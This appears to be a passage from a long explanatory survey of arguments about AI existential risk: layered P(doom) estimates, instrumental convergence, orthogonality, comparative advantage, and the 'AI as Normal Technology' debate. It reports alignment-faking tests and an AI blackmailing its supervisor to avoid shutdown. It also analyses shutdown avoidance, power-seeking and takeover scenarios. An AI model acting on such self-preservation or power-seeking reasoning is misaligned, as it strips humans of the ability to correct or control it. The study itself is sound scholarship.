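The answer is five times as high because the failure of one layer is evidence that the world is hard. After the first layer fails, the chance that the second works is 18%, not 50%. It is 11% for the third if the first two fail, and 10% for the fourth if the first three do. With these figures, the formula gives the correct 33%. The formula is correct because it requires conditional probabilities, but people may put in the figures they would give if nothing had failed yet. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues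 that if we have no reason to favour any possibility, P(doom) is higher than it first seems because of how the layers relate to one another.

The hidden difficulty might be that AI is very good at deceiving people. It would then be hard to align and monitor, and governments might see no reason for a ban until it was too late.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog may have made this mistake in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, the blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns it, and a 70% chance that better methods align it if ordinary training fails. If those methods fail too, the blogger gave a 60% chance that people notice a near miss and shut the AI down, and a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity if they don't. Multiplying the chances that each of these fails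 to happen gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe.

The blogger says that each figure takes the earlier failures into account. Harms replies that the figures may not have moved far enough. For example, if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the blogger expected, yet the blogger still gives the better methods a 70% chance of working. Lowering that figure and the chance of a shutdown to 40% each would triple the risk, to about 8%. The blogger calls it "totally fucking insane" that the risk is even as high as the original 2.6%.

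Sometimes one layer's failure makes another more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the system had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. They conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win support for one. Such a link makes it less likely that all four layers fail, so dependence can also lower P(doom).

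### Conflict, fragility and unrest

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published four commentaries on the survival stories, and Cappelen and colleagues answered them. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc accepts that AI's goals may conflict with human goals but denies that this makes destruction likely. He argues that countries have conflicting goals too, and anyone who predicts they will wipe out humanity has to explain how. Svarc also thinks the argument that AI will seek power proves too little. For example, a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't always want more of them regardless of the consequences.

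Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries restrain each other because each can hurt the other, whereas people may be unable to hurt a much more powerful AI. They also cite newer evidence of misalignment, including tests in which an AI pretended to have accepted new values or tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests show that current alignment methods sometimes fail, but not that such failures would cause human extinction. But Cappelen and colleagues claimed only that nobody should be nearly certain of alignment, not that it was very unlikely. Someone persuaded by Svarc might raise the moderate optimist's figure for alignment from 50% to 80%. P(doom) would then fall from 6.25% to 2.5%, which is still a serious risk.

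Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau might not protect humanity, because AI could do its damage gradually. She compares this to a financial crisis that no single bank causes. Over the years, banks become more closely connected and keep less cash in reserve, until one shock brings many of them down. Fairly weak AI could make society fragile in the same way if governments, armies and companies came to depend on it. The definition of survival also leaves out the possibility that people survive with lives so poor that the outcome is about as bad as extinction.

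Cappelen and colleagues answer that if a weaker AI could destroy humanity over hundreds of years, it is still powerful enough to destroy humanity, so progress stopping at that level wouldn't count as a technical plateau. This keeps the model consistent but makes a technical plateau less likely, because progress would have to stop before AI could do fatal damage even slowly. AI may already be close to having that ability.

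Gradual risk also makes a ban harder to achieve. Vredenburgh considers the precautionary principle, which tells governments to avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. If each new AI system adds a 0.1% risk, no single system seems worth banning, but 50 systems together add nearly 5%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each decision to continue also makes later development more likely, so governments should count some of that later risk now. They agree that politicians may not do so in practice.

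Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that relying on accidents to bring about a ban is unethical and impractical, and that mass unemployment would be a better trigger. If AI took enough jobs, labour movements around the world could force governments to agree to an international ban on the most advanced AI research.

Cappelen and colleagues say they want to make use of accidents, not cause them. They also doubt that unrest over jobs would produce a lasting ban. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed to stop it. A New Jersey law that grew out of fears about automation still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, but it affects one small industry in one American state. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change policy in China, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder it is to give AI up. These are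 good reasons to doubt that job losses alone would lead to a worldwide ban, though they don't rule out job losses contributing to one.

### Stories missing from the list

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the list of stories is incomplete, in particular because it omits futures with many superhuman AIs, where the aligned ones might protect people from the rest. If the moderate optimist adds a fifth story with a 50% chance of working if the other four fail, P(doom) halves, from 6.25% to about 3.1%. A fifth story helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the others. In the example with easy and hard worlds, adding a fifth layer of the same kind lowers the chance of destruction only from 33% to 30%.

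Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's story as an addition, but they aren't sure that many AIs would be safer than one. If, say, 60% of AIs were aligned, a single AI would give humanity a 60% chance of survival. A mixed population that bargained peacefully might let humanity survive with about 60% of the world's resources. But the AIs might fight, and the misaligned ones might be more capable or find it easy to kill everyone.

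They also doubt that they have left out much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Some other reason is possible but unlikely. The comparison is weak because the host knows from experience why people miss parties, and nobody has such experience of superhuman AI.

Dung argues more broadly that the two methods err in opposite directions. If people survive in some way that isn't on Cappelen and colleagues' list, their method has overestimated the risk, so it gives an upper bound. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen in a way that his premises don't cover. Dung therefore recommends using both.

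Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% can't be treated as the two ends of a range for the risk, because Carlsmith's figure covers the years to 2070, the other covers thousands of years, and the 50% estimates are only an illustration. But a reader can make both calculations herself, using the same period and the same definition of catastrophe. If her lower bound is above her upper bound, her estimates contradict each other and she has to change at least one.

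## Common arguments that humanity will be safe

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity could survive powerful AI and combine them. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists several dozen reasons not to worry about AI and observes that many sceptics hold their view because of a clear position on one issue. Some point to past false alarms, or to the fact that machines never evolved a lust for power. Others expect a very intelligent AI to be good, to want people as trading partners, or to spare them because doing so would take almost none of its resources.

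### False alarms and the evidence of survival

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate". He added that AI was developing gradually, which left plenty of time to build in safeguards. In 2017 he could fairly say that AI had developed more slowly than people predicted. That is no longer true, so his conclusion now depends on how closely the warning about AI resembles the earlier predictions that failed.

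Scott Alexander complains on Astral Codex Ten that people often cite one false alarm, such as an old scare about coffee, and conclude that AI will be safe too. A single false alarm shows only that alarms can be false. Shermer appeals to the whole record of past warnings, which gives a base rate, but not one of zero. By Laplace's rule of succession, if 50 warnings of extinction have failed, the chance that the next one comes true is 1/52, or about 2%, which would still be an alarming chance of extinction. If only five past warnings are similar enough to count, perhaps because many developers of the technology in question shared them, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%.

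The record may also be biased, because nobody can look back on their own extinction. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it as a success. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this effect makes historical estimates of such risks too low. They wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. Suppose a giant eruption has probability P of happening in a given million years, and people survive one with probability Q. Among the possible histories in which people survive the period, the share that contain an eruption is

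PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If an eruption had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it, only 9% of the cases in which humanity survived would include an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone.

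Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the survivors' existence is itself evidence. If eruptions were frequent and usually fatal, people would probably not have lasted so long. The chance that n periods contain exactly k eruptions, and that people survive them all, is

(the number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it cancels out when survivors compare values. Suppose they find one eruption in ten periods. That record is about 40 times as probable if P is 10% as if P is 50%, whether eruptions usually kill everyone or hardly anyone. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the true one, as it is for someone who tosses a coin many times. According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the supposed bias also depends on a very specific choice of which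 observers to count.

Thomas explains the mistake with a fishing net. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching only big fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, people's existence is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

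If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival shows that natural disasters rarely cause extinction. It is much weaker evidence about AI, which has existed for very little of that time. Shermer's record also includes false alarms, such as those about overpopulation, that the anthropic shadow doesn't affect because the predicted disaster would have left plenty of survivors. Those failures suggest that people who predict catastrophe are often wrong, which is a good reason to examine the case for AI risk sceptically. But someone who has examined it should give more weight to what she found than to how unrelated warnings turned out.

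### Machines without a drive to dominate

The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll in which 35% of people who put the existential risk from AI below 1% said that AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends this view in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made much the same argument a year later in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The argument has four premises.

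1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
2. People want to dominate others because they are products of natural selection, which is competitive.
3. Engineers design AI, so it won't have this desire unless they put it there.
4. An AI that has no desire to dominate won't try to take power.

Zador and LeCun use other animals to argue that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. Pinker writes that a designed AI could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat, as a creature that seeks dominance.

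People who fear AI can accept nearly all of this and still reject the last premise, because an AI might want power as a means to something else. Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Surviving, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources help with almost any final goal, so he expects many kinds of agent to pursue them. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an AI that can set itself subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive". But his example of an AI that wanted to survive was a chatbot that had been instructed to pursue its goal no matter what.

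In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out mathematically which choices she would probably make. In a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her resources or power. When she has more options or faces a series of decisions, three biases appear.

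The first bias is towards acts with predictable results. Suppose Sia's random desires give each outcome a value with standard deviation σ. The expected value of an act with one certain outcome then also has standard deviation σ, while that of an act with four equally likely outcomes has a standard deviation of only σ/2, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. Acts whose expected values vary more are more often the best of three or more options, and also more often the worst.

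Sia also tends to keep her present desires, because with different ones she would probably make choices she now dislikes. And she favours choices that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, and cares only about which prize she gets, she takes today's only if she likes it best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

None of these biases amounts to a drive for power. Gallow describes a game of Russian roulette in which anyone who declines to play leaves alive, and anyone who plays and survives gets to choose again. Playing gives Sia more possible later choices, so her bias towards choices makes her more likely to play. An act can also be more likely than another without being likely. If you ask people for a number up to a billion, more of them will say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. *A Timing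 Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

Like Svarc, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, he argues, an AI that finds power useful would disempower humanity only if it cared too little about that outcome to refrain.

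*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends instrumental convergence. Tarsney proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer some kinds of power, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes wants the ability to bring about the few good ones. The prediction that AI will seek power is strongest for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It is much weaker if AI enters a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and many others would obstruct it.

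Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone is no reason to expect an AI to want power. But they don't show that AI will lack other reasons to seek it. Companies have a motive to build AI that pursues difficult tasks persistently, and power could help it complete them.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

Some people expect a superintelligence to be good because it will be wise. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* gives a version of this argument in which any sufficiently smart mind will recognise certain moral truths as correct and adopt them. This would keep humanity safe only if moral truths exist regardless of what anyone wants, a superintelligence discovers them and acts on them, and acting on them means sparing humanity. The step from knowing to acting needs the most support, because people often know that a lie is wrong and tell it anyway.

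Bostrom denies that step with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A superintelligence could want only to make paperclips or, in one of Gallow's examples, to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. It might know everything about morality and have no interest in it. Even an AI that cared about morality might be a danger to humanity, because it might agree with people who think suffering is so bad that the universe would be better off without us.

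*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes cases in which an AI's environment gives it reason to change its own goal, and offers them as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis. They don't refute the weaker version, because they don't show that any combination of intelligence and goals is impossible. Gallow argues that even if an intelligent agent could want anything, an AI trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. This is a good objection to treating orthogonality as a forecast, but it doesn't support the idea that intelligence makes an AI good, because the AI's desire would come from its training.

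Pinker argues in Popular Science for a more modest link between intelligence and good behaviour. Warnings about AI often feature a machine that follows an order too literally, such as one that floods a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

Thorstad tried a similar case on OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. He also argues that AI learns unintended goals less often as it becomes more capable and trains in more varied situations. The AI in a standard example, which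 learned to hoard keys instead of using them to open chests, was a very simple system trained only on one game.

This is decent evidence that capable AI understands what people want, but understanding isn't enough to make it safe, as ChatGPT's encouragement of some users' delusions showed. Developers may be able to train an AI to care about what people want, but safety would then depend on how well the training works, which is the alignment problem the argument was supposed to remove.

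### Comparative advantage

Some people hope that David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage would lead a superintelligence to trade with humanity instead of destroying it. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky describes and rejects this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*.

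A small example shows how the law works. In one hour, an AI and a person can each produce one of the following.

| Producer | Designs | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

In the time it takes to do one repair, the AI could make one design, while the person could make only a fifth of a design. Suppose they agree to trade half a design for each repair. In an hour the person makes five repairs and receives 2.5 designs, when she could have made only one herself. The AI gives up 2.5 designs for repairs that would have taken it as long as making five. Both gain, although the AI is 100 times as fast at designing and 20 times as fast at repairs.

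The theorem is valid, but it compares trade only with leaving each other alone. The hope that AI will spare humanity also depends on the premise that an AI which gains from trade will keep its trading partners alive and let them keep what they own. In the example, the AI would never pay more than five designs for an hour of the person's work, because it can do the same five repairs in three minutes, the time it takes to make five designs. If her food and housing cost more than five designs an hour, she can't live on her wages.

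The theorem also doesn't rule out the AI taking her land and energy. Suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could run the AI for five minutes. The AI could use them to make about eight designs, which is more than it would gain even if she worked for nothing. Trading with her is better for the AI than ignoring her, but taking her land is better still. Yudkowsky gives two precedents. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work no longer always paid for its hay, and many horses went to glue factories. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there and let them keep their land, but the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

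Defenders of the argument can answer that seizing property has drawbacks for AIs too. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes a future in which many AIs work within the existing economy and respect property because each benefits from secure property rights. People could then live on income from land or shares even if their labour was worth almost nothing. That future is possible, but people would be safe in it only while the law and a balance of power among the AIs held. If those broke down, comparative advantage wouldn't protect anyone.

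### Sparing humanity at almost no cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online exchanges with Soares that a superintelligence might spare people even if it cared about them only slightly, because sparing them would take so little of its resources. The argument assumes that the share of resources needed is tiny, that the AI cares about people at all, and that it has no other reason to kill them.

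Yudkowsky estimates that if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than half a billionth. The AI should leave the gap if it values human survival at more than that fraction of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. An AI that valued human survival at one millionth of everything else would be willing to give up 2,200 times as much energy as the gap requires.

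Yudkowsky disputes the argument that the size of the solar system is enough to protect humanity from AI. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about $77. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford it. His whole fortune would cover only about two billion such gifts, and he could spend $77 on far more things than that, so he would need some reason to choose you.

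Yudkowsky's billionaire comparison refutes the argument he was addressing, that an AI would spare humanity simply because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, which assumes the AI already has some concern for people, because a billionaire who likes you a little may well give you $77.

Christiano's argument is more vulnerable if the AI cares about the wrong thing. An AI that slightly likes something about humans might find a substitute for them, as the imaginary chatbot Mink did.

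The sunlight may also be the smallest part of what an AI would lose by sparing people. Bostrom points out that people could be a threat to a superintelligence as well as a source of materials. If leaving them free carried a one-in-a-million chance that they would build a rival and the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be 2,200 times the loss of the sunlight. An AI that cared slightly about people might deal with the threat by taking away their power instead of killing them. Yudkowsky estimates that keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But people who survived that way would have permanently lost control of their future, which most definitions of existential risk count as a catastrophe.

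### The same moves on the alarming side

Shermer generalizes from a biased sample, and his argument would be weak even without the bias because the sample contains nothing like a superintelligence. People who fear AI make a similar mistake when they rely on examples that ended in ruin, such as the Aztecs or horses. They leave out weaker groups that stayed independent, as well as animals, such as cats, that did well because people liked them.

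An AI could resemble Pinker's shmoos, but he gives little reason to think that it probably will. The claim that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and obey them also presents a possibility as a likelihood. Bostrom makes the same error in the opposite direction when he argues from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. If an AI could want anything, it could also want something harmless, and Gallow concludes that the three biases give Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best.

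The argument from trade applies a valid theorem outside its conditions. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about power in 2021 that is easy to misapply in the same way. They showed that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the situations an agent can reach, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves only one option, so they concluded that such agents tend to avoid it. They also conjectured that agents would take resources at others' expense.

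Thorstad tests the reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either engineers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sophisticated AI would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down. If the AI would see this, counting an agent's options is a poor way to predict what it will do.

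Christiano is right that an AI would have good reason to spare people if it cared even slightly about them as they are and didn't see them as a threat. Yudkowsky is also right that a superintelligence with no concern for people would have no reason to leave them any sunlight. The two claims are compatible, and which one applies depends on what AI systems come to want. Gallow thinks people can find that out only through careful empirical work.

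## AI as Normal Technology: reassurance from history

The arguments from trade and moral insight depend on what a superintelligence would choose to do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) instead bases its reassurance on how long societies took to absorb earlier inventions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, wrote the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers often treat the two as rivals.

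Narayanan and Kapoor count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

### Why they expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic change into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Models can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades.

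Narayanan explains why in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk to AI researchers. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove its machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried to swap the steam boilers for electric generators, but this didn't work. The benefits came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the assembly line. This took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

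Caution also slows adoption. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes the essay's evidence for this at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test for safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn by crashing.

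Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think that people get most of their power from learning and tools, not biology, and that AI is one more tool. More intelligence wouldn't remove every obstacle. Nobody can predict the exact weather a year ahead, and a new medicine may need 10 to 15 years of trials, however clever its inventor is.

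If AI does good or harm only when people deploy it, people have many chances to shape the results. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to monitor and audit AI systems and limit what each system can do. They think these measures can keep AI under control even if nobody solves alignment.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that the argument about jobs is separate from the argument about safety. A criminal can use a new AI system without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it. Slow adoption may even make this danger worse, if a hospital takes ten years to install defences against an attack that someone can launch tomorrow. The paper's case for safety therefore depends on "resilience", the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, it calls for laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen orders better, and for governments to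 help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws.

### Forecasts and recommendations

The normal-technology view combines claims about what will happen with advice about what people should do.

| Claim | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025 | Forecast | Compare the two |
| Organisations will take decades to adapt to AI | Forecast | Measure how work changes |
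| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events | Forecast | Score both on the same questions |
| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Forecast | Run experiments |
| People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Forecast | Wait, though a failure could show sooner |
| Governments should invest in resilience and not restrict AI development | Recommendation | Compare the effects of both policies |
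| Nobody should let AI own and run companies | Recommendation | Partly a question of values |

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" by about 2035. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor.

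*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts slow adoption, not slow invention, so a single impressive or disappointing model wouldn't change the forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) discourages readers from agreeing with the thesis just because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a letdown.

In the guide, they also call their thesis "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". That description fits the claim that AI affects society only when people use it, which is consistent with *AI 2027*. But the forecast that adaptation will take decades is a strong claim, and evidence for the weak one doesn't support it.

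The view in "AI as Normal Technology" is "as much a prescription as a prediction". Narayanan expects office workers to resemble crane operators, who let a machine do the heavy lifting but stay in control. This forecast could fail if companies find that they can make more money without the worker and ignore the advice to keep people in control.

The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get the two to commit to a date for transformative AI. Others who expect slow change have given numbers. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a talk in which the economist Tyler Cowen said human bottlenecks would let AI raise annual growth only from about 2% to 2.5%. After 20 years, that would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise be.

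### Is AI like electricity?

Electricity is a fair comparison in several ways. It was useful in almost every industry, but people needed other inventions before they could benefit from it. Its users did most of the work of adapting, not the power companies. A company that keeps its records in old software and much of its knowledge in its employees' heads also has to do most of the work of adapting to AI itself.

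AI reaches its users much more easily than electricity did. Electricity companies had to run wires to every building, while an AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but answer that "deployment is not diffusion", since a person who can open a chatbot may not use it for anything important.

AI can also help with its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory or write a training manual, but AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, and the AI Futures Project expects it to help overcome bureaucratic obstacles too. Thompson makes the related point that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Past technologies can't show how fast people adapt when the technology helps them do it.

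The 40-year figure also comes from a single case, the electrification of factories. Narayanan now expects AI to fundamentally reorganise work in "a couple of decades", about half that time. That may be a sensible adjustment, but it is based on his judgement about how AI differs from electricity rather than on historical measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a historically grounded default for comparison with more dramatic accounts. It is a simple starting point because it assumes that AI will spread for the same reasons and against the same obstacles as earlier technologies. However, their full forecast also assumes that these obstacles will hold even as AI improves, that people will choose to stay in control, and that they can control AI without solving alignment, and each of these assumptions needs its own evidence.

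The future Narayanan describes isn't very ordinary. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes his prediction that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work they can't specify that precisely, such as deciding what to do next. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects to the label because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. "Normal" may describe how AI spreads, but it is a misleading word for that future.

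In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the burden of proof once fell on people who said AI would manage some task, but that after so much progress, anyone who says AI can't learn a task should explain why. This is a reasonable reply to claims that something is impossible, but it doesn't establish when AI will learn the task or how long a hospital will then take to let AI do it.

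### Can risk probabilities guide policy?

A year before their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on P(doom). They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for AI.

A car insurer estimates the chance of an accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI for forecasters to estimate its probability this way. In their view, the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

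A tested theory can support forecasts of events that have no precedent. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often large ones happen and how much damage they do. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

The remaining option is to trust the judgement of forecasters with good records. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. None of them has a record of forecasting extinctions, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to them.

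Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting records can't be used to identify people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score, or a hundred million with another common scoring rule.

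Those enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the difference between them hard to distinguish from luck. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 questions are enough with the Brier score, or about 800 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected in principle. A better objection is that nobody can show that someone who does well on 800 questions about, say, earthquakes and bank failures would also do well on extinction by AI.

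Critics reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. On average, the rule is worth the money if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower. The AI Futures Project likewise objects to the assumption that very uncertain people should act as if they were sure of safety. Its example is early March 2020, when some people thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for.

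*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let the public see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of well-defined milestones can be useful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams.

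On extinction risk, "AI as Normal Technology" places the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict others' freedom. It argues that citizens are entitled to reasons they can examine, and that a probability estimate without a method behind it doesn't provide any. It recommends that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

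This is a good argument against justifying an expensive ban with a figure alone, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay also asked why policies shouldn't have to work if the risk is high, since uncertainty means it could be high as well as low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They may be able to judge the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but people who favour restrictions may be able to do the same.

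Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that P(doom) estimates are much use to policymakers, because people interpret the same number so differently. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic.

*AI as Normal Technology* also distinguishes speculative risks from other risks. It calls a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, as happened with an asteroid that briefly had an estimated 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It classes catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. There is more evidence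 for estimating the risk of nuclear war than the risk from AI, but this is a difference of degree.

### The exchange with the AI 2027 authors

The AI Futures Project's main objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, even though the boldest users determine the pace of change. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models for research, so the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI hardly affect them.

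The AI Futures Project also sees no reason for progress to stop near human ability. Self-driving cars took two decades, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently AI learned rather than a fixed limit. People have also kept getting better at forecasting. Researchers found amateurs who beat political pundits, then showed that teams did better still, though someone in 1980 might have thought the pundits were as good as anyone could be.

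In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this objection misses their point. They compare AI with people who use the best tools available, including AI, so better AI makes those people more capable too. They also doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

Both sides could be right, one about AI companies and the other about the wider economy. An AI company might develop extremely capable AI using little more than computing power and its own staff, while drug trials still take ten years. The economy would then change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the greatest danger would be inside the company, where their argument from slow adoption is weakest.

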